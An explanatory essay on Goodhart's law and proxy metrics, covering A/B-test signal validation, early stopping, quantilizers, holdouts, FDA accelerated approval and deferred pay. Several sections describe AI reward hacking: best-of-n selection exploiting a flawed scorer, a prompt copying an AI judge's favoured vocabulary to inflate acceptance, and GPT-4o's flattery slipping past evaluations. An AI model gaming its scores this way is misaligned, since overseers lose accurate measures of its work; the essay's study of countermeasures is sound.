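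Niacin's failure may be less surprising than it seems. At the rate found in the statin trials, a drug that lowered LDL by a further 0.25 mmol/L would prevent only about 6 per cent of events, and even a large trial could miss that. Still, neither drug works mainly by increasing LDL receptors. A regulator who relied on the LDL evidence for a new drug would have good reason to ask first whether the drug works as the successful ones did. (Amgen, which makes evolocumab, is among the affiliations of the review by Soran and colleagues, though the failures it describes are well documented.)

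### When the same luck enters both measures

Online platforms can compare hundreds of past experiments, but most changes to a website have tiny effects. Much of each measured effect therefore comes from chance differences between the groups of users. If the treated group happens to contain more keen users, the change will seem to have raised both S and V.

Sigerson and colleagues describe taking the records of past experiments and reshuffling at random which users count as treated. Every true effect in these placebo experiments is zero. Yet the apparent effects on the short-term signal S and long-term value V will still correlate strongly, as they would for any two measures that correlate across people.

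In general,

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of errors

In the table, the errors in S and V are assumed to have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The second row uses the numbers from a simulation in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023).

| Correlation of true effects | Correlation of measured effects | The same with ten times as many users per test |
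|---|---|---|
| No true effects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.30 |

In the last row, changes that raise S usually lower V, but the measured effects suggest the opposite unless the tests are much larger. This could happen to the shop with the teasing headlines. More tests of the same size would only estimate the wrong figure of 0.30 more precisely.

Netflix has found the same bias in real data. Bibaut and colleagues compared effects on a short-term and a long-term measure across 96 pairs of treated and control groups. When they kept only a million users from each experiment, the slope between the two effects was about 50 per cent steeper than with 15 million. A company that used the steeper slope would overestimate the long-term effect of every change that raised S.

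### Splitting each experiment in two

One fix is to split the users in each experiment at random into two halves, each with its own treated and control groups. The company measures the effect on S in one half and the effect on V in the other. The change has the same true effect in both halves, but the chance differences between treated and control users are independent. If the treated group in one half happens to contain more keen users, the measured effect on S rises there, but the measured effect on V in the other half is unaffected. The false link between the two measured effects therefore disappears in placebo experiments.

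The slope still needs correcting, because errors in the measured effects on S shrink it. Halving the users doubles the variance of these errors, so if it was twice the variance of the true effects, it is now four times as large. The measured effects then have five times the variance of the true ones, and an ordinary regression would give a slope only a fifth of its true size. The company instead divides the covariance between S in one half and V in the other by the covariance between S in one half and S in the other. Chance errors then average out of both covariances, although the estimate can still be imprecise if there are few experiments.

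Bibaut and colleagues extend the idea as far as possible, comparing each user with all the other users in the same experiment. This is slow with millions of users, so they also offer a shortcut, which estimates the covariance of the errors from a large sample of users and subtracts it. At Netflix, the shortcut reduced the typical bias in the covariance by about 63 per cent. They measured this bias against the same method's results on the full experiments, so the test shows that the correction makes small experiments agree more closely with large ones, but it doesn't show that the large ones are free of bias.

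### Learning a signal from an archive of tests

A platform can use its archive of past experiments to grade the measures it already has. *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues, 2024) does this for the video company ShareChat. It counts how often each measure missed a change known to matter and how often it moved significantly in the wrong direction. Three measures, including daily users and time spent, never made the second error. Testing all three together, with a correction for the extra chances of a false alarm, required up to 3.5 times fewer users to reach the same statistical power as testing daily users alone.

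A good signal has to respond to changes (sensitivity) and point in the same direction as V (alignment). In the archive that Zito and colleagues studied, there was a trade-off between the two. The early effect on the company's main metric was the best aligned measure but also the least sensitive. They therefore searched for Pareto optimal weighted averages of several measures, where no other weighting would improve one quality without making the other worse.

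The researchers chose one of these weighted averages and tried it on more than 500 later experiments. It showed a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the early main metric. When the late effect on the main metric was significant, the new signal had detected it 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for the early main metric. The signal was never significant in the wrong direction in these experiments, and in other analyses this happened less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the "long-term" outcome they used to build the signal was the number of daily users in the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the signal may not work over a year.

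Tripuraneni and colleagues combine sensitivity and alignment in one number, the correlation between the measured effect on S and the true effect on V:

quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + error variance / variance of true effects on S)

The error variance shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best signal depends on the size of the test. Suppose the true effects on signal A correlate at 0.9 with those on V, but in a small test A's error variance is 8 times the variance of its true effects. Signal B's true effects correlate at only 0.6 with those on V, but its error variance is 0.44 times the variance of its true effects.

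| Signal | Quality in a small test | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|
| A, well aligned but noisy | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| B, less aligned but sensitive | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues used 307 past experiments on a Google recommendation system to build a composite of three measures whose weights change with the size of the test. On held-out experiments, its correlation with the true long-term effect was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier composite with fixed weights and 0.26 for the best single measure. These gains are modest, and 0.30 is still a low correlation. If effects follow normal distributions centred on zero, the signal and the true long-term effect have the same sign in about 60 per cent of experiments. Companies' decisions should be better than this figure suggests, because many of the mismatches must involve changes with almost no effect and companies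 usually act only on significant results.

Sometimes the main metric is available during the test but is too noisy to base a decision on alone. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) recommends using a weighted average of the effects on the signal and on the main metric. In 15 Netflix tests with plays as the main metric and clicks as the signal, clicks changed significantly in about 60 per cent of the treated groups and plays in about 25 per cent. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best average put all the weight on clicks. With 5 million, plays received 48 per cent of the weight, and with 25 million, about 90 per cent.

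Relying on the signal alone is riskier in large tests. A change that has no effect on V may still affect S, because the two are not perfectly aligned. A small test will usually miss that effect, but a large one will detect it. In Chou's simulations, the share of useless changes that passed a test on the signal alone therefore rose with the number of users. If effects on S are as likely to be positive as negative, that share approaches one half. Giving the main metric more weight as tests grow avoids this.

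### Where the archive runs out

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where most experts preferred signals learned from experiments to signals learned from differences between people. But few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. A composite signal needs at least as many experiments as it has measures, and usually many more, because the effects are small and the estimates imprecise. A company with 12 long experiments might use them to check one simple signal, but could not learn reliable weights for ten measures.

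Teams tend to stop tests with very large or bad early effects, so the long experiments are also an unusual selection. A composite learned from them has to extrapolate when a new change moves S a long way. Most changes in the archive looked neutral or good, so the company also has to assume that a fall in S predicts harm as reliably as a rise predicts benefit. For example, longer visits might do little for loyalty while much shorter visits drive people away, and an archive with few such failures would not show this.

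A signal may also work for only one class of change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a signal learned from notification experiments could be very misleading in a ranking experiment, and that even notification experiments become outdated as the notifications change. At least one participant thought that broader measures could work across classes. Both views are reasonable if what matters is how a change works, as with the drugs that lower LDL. Changes to two different parts of a service may belong in the same class if both help people find what they want sooner, while two notification experiments may belong in different classes if one sends more useful messages and the other sends more messages.

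Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that new experiments come from the same population as the old ones. They found no strong evidence against this in their archive, but it may stop being true once teams know which signal will decide whether their change goes ahead. The team that sends a notification every seven days is an example. Suppose that in past experiments, half of the effect on activity on day 7 remained on day 60, and that each notification raises activity by 6 per cent, but only on the day it arrives. The signal predicts a gain of 3 per cent on day 60, but the true gain is zero, because the nearest notifications arrive on days 56 and 63.

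Splitting the old experiments would not have prevented this error, because their relation between day 7 and day 60 was real, but none of them had raised activity only on every seventh day. If the company used average activity over the first week instead, the forecast would fall to about 0.4 per cent, but the team could then raise the average by sending notifications every day. The archive would contain no evidence about this tactic until some tests of it had run for 60 days, and one or two such tests among a hundred older ones would hardly change the weights.

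## Limiting the pressure and checking against late outcomes

A company that knows its signal is imperfect usually has to keep using it, because it cannot wait a year before every decision. It can reduce the damage by optimising the signal less strongly, or by measuring V later, but early enough to change course.

### Stopping early

Stopping early means ending the optimisation while S could still rise. This helps against failures that appear only under strong pressure, such as extremal Goodhart, heavy-tailed errors, and bypasses that people use once they run out of honest ways to raise S. It does little about a bypass that is easy from the start, such as skipping a glass of water.

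The best stopping point can come early. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 5 per cent are worthless and score well only because of a flaw in the program. The chosen answer's average quality is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n + 1), which is highest at n = 4.

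| Answers to choose from | Average rank by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that average quality has at most one peak as n grows, which makes the best n easy to find. This holds if quality rises and then falls with the score, as it does here, but a more irregular relation can produce several peaks. Their method needs the true quality of a sample of answers, which a slower and more expensive judge can sometimes provide. If V takes a year to arrive, the stopping point has to come from an earlier round of optimisation or from an assumption about how wrong the signal can be.

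*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such an assumption. Its experiments trained programs on proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, and in 19.3 per cent of them the true reward rose and then fell. The stopping rule treats the proxy and the true reward as two directions that differ by at most an angle θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could be as much as φ + θ away from the true one, so it is sure to do no harm only if φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. In practice, this means stopping when

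gain in proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × largest possible gain per unit of distance

If θ is 30 degrees, the program should stop when a step gains less than half as much as the steepest possible step. This rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as even one possible true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. The rule gives no guarantee if the real angle is larger than the designer assumed.

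A less demanding approach is to watch a second measure and keep old versions of the model. *EvalStop* (2026), a system for managing AI training jobs on shared computers, ends a job when an evaluation score falls a set number of times in a row, and keeps the best version from before the falls. This protects only against faults that the evaluation can detect, so it would not have caught the flattery in GPT-4o.

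### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another way to limit the pressure, which she called a quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary options, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by S and picks at random from the top fraction q, with common options more likely than rare ones. When q is 1, this is the same as ordinary choice, and as q approaches zero it becomes maximisation of S.

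To see how much harm this can do, let p(a) be the chance that ordinary choice produces option a, and let c(a) be the harm from a that S does not measure, which is zero or more. The quantilizer drops everything below the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining chances by 1/q so that they add up to 1. Therefore

quantilizer's chance of choosing a ≤ p(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

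expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from ordinary choice

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of ordinary choice. Suppose one ordinary option in 100,000 is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm, and S measures the value of every other option correctly. Ordinary choice then has an expected harm of 0.01, and the quantilizer's is at most 1. If the disaster had the highest S, a maximiser would choose it every time.

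The table shows the trade-off for different values of q when S has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column is the average S minus the largest possible expected harm.

| q | Average S | Largest possible chance of disaster | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.93 |
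| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 100 | −6.63 |

The harm reaches its limit only if every disastrous option is in the top fraction q by S. If disasters were unrelated to S, the quantilizer would cause no more of them than ordinary choice does. But Taylor proved that no rule with the same guarantee against harm can achieve a higher S.

The guarantee helps little when ordinary choice is already dangerous. If one ordinary option in 100 is a disaster, the upper limit on the chance of disaster at q = 0.01 is 100 per cent, which is no protection. Even if only one in 1,000 is a disaster, the best guarantee comes from discarding only about the lowest fifth of options, which is hardly different from ordinary choice. In the example of scored answers, 5 per cent of ordinary answers exploit the flaw. Choosing at random from the top 30 per cent gives an average quality of 0.69,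 better than best-of-n with any n, but choosing from the top 1 per cent gives 0.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly argues that limiting how far a system may move from its usual behaviour gives little protection if the flaw is close to that behaviour. In one case Wahi describes, a revised prompt copied the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. This raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

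*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee fails if ordinary actions can have unlimited benefits, as well as unlimited harms, that S doesn't measure. The benefits may offset the harms across all ordinary actions, but the top fraction q might contain only the harmful ones. If the possible harm has a known limit, either maximising S or imitating people gives a better guarantee.

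Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations for each. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise that reward fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee for only one of those two, a pinball game. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the theory's rule.

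Repeated choices weaken the protection further, because a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look ordinary. If a system chooses from the top half of options every week for a year, it can make a particular sequence of 52 choices 2^52 (about 4.5 quadrillion) times as likely. To keep that increase within a factor of 100 over the whole year, the system could discard only about the lowest 8 per cent of options each week.

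The guarantee also doesn't cover people who respond to being measured. A reader of *When to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests paying teachers for passing a threshold instead of for the highest test scores, so that good teachers could pass without teaching to the test. Another reader replies that nothing limits how far teachers might exploit the measure. The Texas ratings used thresholds, and schools near the higher pass mark still found it worthwhile to move low scorers out of the count.

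### Keeping a holdout

A long-running holdout can detect failures from any of the four mechanisms, because it measures V itself. It may sacrifice little value directly. If a year of changes makes a service 5 per cent more valuable, withholding them from 1 per cent of users loses about 0.05 per cent of the total value. Engineers must also keep the old version working. The experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought at least some long experiments were usually worth the lost value and extra work, because a company cannot validate a signal without them.

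Comparing users who received many changes with a holdout group that received none does not show which changes were harmful. If a ranking algorithm learns from everyone's behaviour, the changes may also alter what the holdout group sees, making the comparison less clean. Training a separate algorithm on the holdout group's data avoids this, but the groups then also differ in how much data their algorithms learn from, with the holdout group's having far less.

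A holdout also helps only if someone is willing to undo a change the company adopted a year ago, even if other teams have since built on it and customers have come to expect it.

### Provisional approval of cancer drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made provisional decisions of this kind since 1992. Under its accelerated approval programme, a company can sell a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. Otherwise, it can withdraw the approval.

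For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed all 167 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 61 per cent had been converted to regular approval, 19 per cent had been withdrawn and 20 per cent were still undecided. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

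Conversion to regular approval is weaker evidence of benefit than it appears. In a 2024 study, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Only 43 per cent had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life (The ASCO Post, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*), yet the FDA had converted 63 per cent (Oncology Nursing News, *Less Than Half of Recently Approved Cancer Drugs Show a Clinical Benefit*). At least nine of the 46 therefore gained regular approval without showing either benefit. This can happen because many confirmatory trials measure another surrogate. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite evidence that this was true of more than half of accelerated approvals. A late check that measures only S cannot test the link between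 S and V.

Naci and colleagues estimated what patients gained by not having to wait for confirmation. They studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who received early access to cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020. Early access gave them about 76,000 extra years of life and cost Medicare $263,000 per year gained. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. About 45 per cent of the patients received a drug for a use with a proven survival benefit, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. These are model estimates, and they probably make early access look better than it was, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assumed it was for one that prolonged life.

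Requiring confirmation before approval would therefore have led to many deaths. Most of the harm from provisional approval depends on how long mistakes last. Tibau and colleagues found that drug uses later withdrawn stayed approved for a median of 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial had already started when the FDA approved them, and 7.3 years if it had not. Only 31 uses were withdrawn, and the times varied widely, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a difference is plausible, because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug without one, and a company has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the drug's sales.

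In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, and required companies to report on progress every six months. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes also allow the agency to withdraw approvals more quickly.

Withdrawals had already been getting faster. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), the American Association for Cancer Research's summary of the Liu study, reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017. Part of this fall could be due to the study's timing, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn by the time of the study.

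*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) found that 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their trials.

The programme also covers only some of the decisions that rely on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a 2026 study of cancer drugs for adults, in which most approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Regular approval does not carry the same duty to confirm the benefit later. The diabetes drug rosiglitazone also had regular approval, and regulators took about ten years to act on its risks.

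### Paying people after the outcome

A late check gives people little reason to avoid a bypass if they have already been paid. Deferred reward makes some of their pay depend on V, or at least on a later signal. A company may pay its managers in shares that they cannot sell for several years (vesting). It may also use a clawback, which lets it recover a bonus if the results behind it turn out to be false. Deferred reward is most useful against causal and adversarial Goodhart when the people being paid know things that others cannot check, as mortgage lenders did about their borrowers.

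Some of the best evidence on long-term pay comes from close shareholder votes. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies where proposals for long-term executive pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. Whether such a proposal passed was close to random. After the votes, the companies where proposals passed had higher value and better operating performance, and invested more in innovation.

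But a vesting date can become a new short-term target. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that growth in research spending and other investment was lower when more of a chief executive's shares were about to vest. The executive benefits greatly from a high share price when the shares vest, even if the price does not last.

Clawbacks can also push people towards other ways of raising reported profits. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied companies that had adopted clawbacks voluntarily and found that managers relied less on accounting choices to raise profits and more on business decisions such as cutting research spending. A clawback for false accounts does not cover such cuts, which may harm the company more than the accounting choices would.

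Long research grants give scientists money now and judge their results later. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute gives five-year awards, tolerates early failure and often renews, while the government grants usually have shorter review cycles. The institute's scientists produced 39 per cent more papers, and 96 per cent more papers among the most cited 1 per cent. They also had more failures, as we would expect if they took more risks. However, the institute chose its scientists for their promise and funded them generously, so the length of the awards may explain only part of the difference. The study also measures success partly by citations, which are themselves a proxy for scientific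 value.

The main objection to deferred reward is that delay weakens motivation. If someone values money a year from now at 80 per cent of money today, a bonus in five years is worth 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of its face value. A company would have to offer a bonus about three times as large to provide the same incentive as an immediate one. The later outcome also depends more on luck and other people's work, which makes the bonus riskier.

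Delay had a much stronger effect in an experiment with schoolchildren in and around Chicago. Steven Levitt and colleagues report in *The Behavioralist Goes to School* (2016) that rewards handed out straight after a test improved scores, but the same rewards had no effect when they came a month later. Executives are presumably more patient, but the result suggests a risk in deferring all of someone's pay. If a clinic paid its coaches only for patients' health a year later, they might stop gaming the weigh-in but also stop trying to help patients. Paying a modest part early and the rest later keeps some motivation while reducing the reward for gaming.

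### Fifty-two updates before the first result

Even a perfect late check may come after many more decisions. The number of updates made before anyone can judge the first one is

delay until V is known / time between updates

If a company updates its service every week and V takes a year to measure, the company makes 52 updates before it learns the result of the first. If a flaw in the signal makes each update reduce V by 0.2 per cent, those 52 updates together reduce V by about 10 per cent.

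| Time between updates | Updates before the first result | Loss of V by then |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 9.9% |
| One month | 12 | 2.4% |
| Three months | 4 | 0.8% |
| One year | 1 | 0.2% |

The same ratio applies to drug approvals. Between 2013 and 2023, the FDA granted about 12 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs a year. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years, so the FDA would typically grant about 45 more approvals before withdrawing a mistaken one.

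Updating less often would also delay the gains from good updates. A company can instead use an intermediate outcome, such as visits after three months, so that it makes 13 weekly updates before seeing the outcome rather than 52. It can also slow down only the changes whose early effects are most likely to reverse, such as changes to quality or prices, and keep updating button colours every week.

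A holdout that receives none of the 52 updates makes the loss much easier to detect. A difference of 9.9 per cent is about 50 times as large as one of 0.2 per cent, so detecting it takes about 1/2,500 as many users. The company can then give new groups different subsets of the updates to find the ones responsible, but the answer may take another year.

Another safeguard is to re-estimate the relation between S and V as new outcomes arrive. If V takes a year to observe, today's estimate describes signals that people produced at least a year ago, under the pressure at that time. Mortgage lenders waited even longer, because the default model predicted defaults within two years. The model's full error on loans made in 2004 became clear only in 2006, when lenders were making loans on which it would do far worse.

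A fall in the correlation between S and V may be a false alarm caused only by range restriction. A growing gap between predicted and actual V at the same S gives the company a better warning that people have found new ways to raise the signal, because selecting on S alone does not create such a gap.

Detecting a change also takes many experiments. Suppose the correlation between interventions' effects on S and V falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Even if the company could measure each effect exactly, it would need about 140 new interventions to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, which would take almost 12 years at 12 long experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues warn that real validations often lack the statistical power to detect such failures, so finding no change is weak evidence that the signal still works.

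The first results to arrive may also be unusually good. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that cancer drugs with a survival benefit gained regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for other drugs that gained it. Judging a surrogate by the first drugs to be confirmed would therefore make it look better than it is. It is fairer to choose a group of approvals at the start and count those still undecided separately.

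Some checks can reveal a problem within days, without waiting for V. A clinic can test whether patients are dehydrated at the weigh-in, a school authority can watch for a sudden rise in special education near a pass mark, and a platform can check whether people who make long visits still look at prices. These checks work only for bypasses that someone has already thought of. People can also learn to satisfy them, so it helps to choose some of them at random and keep them out of anyone's targets.
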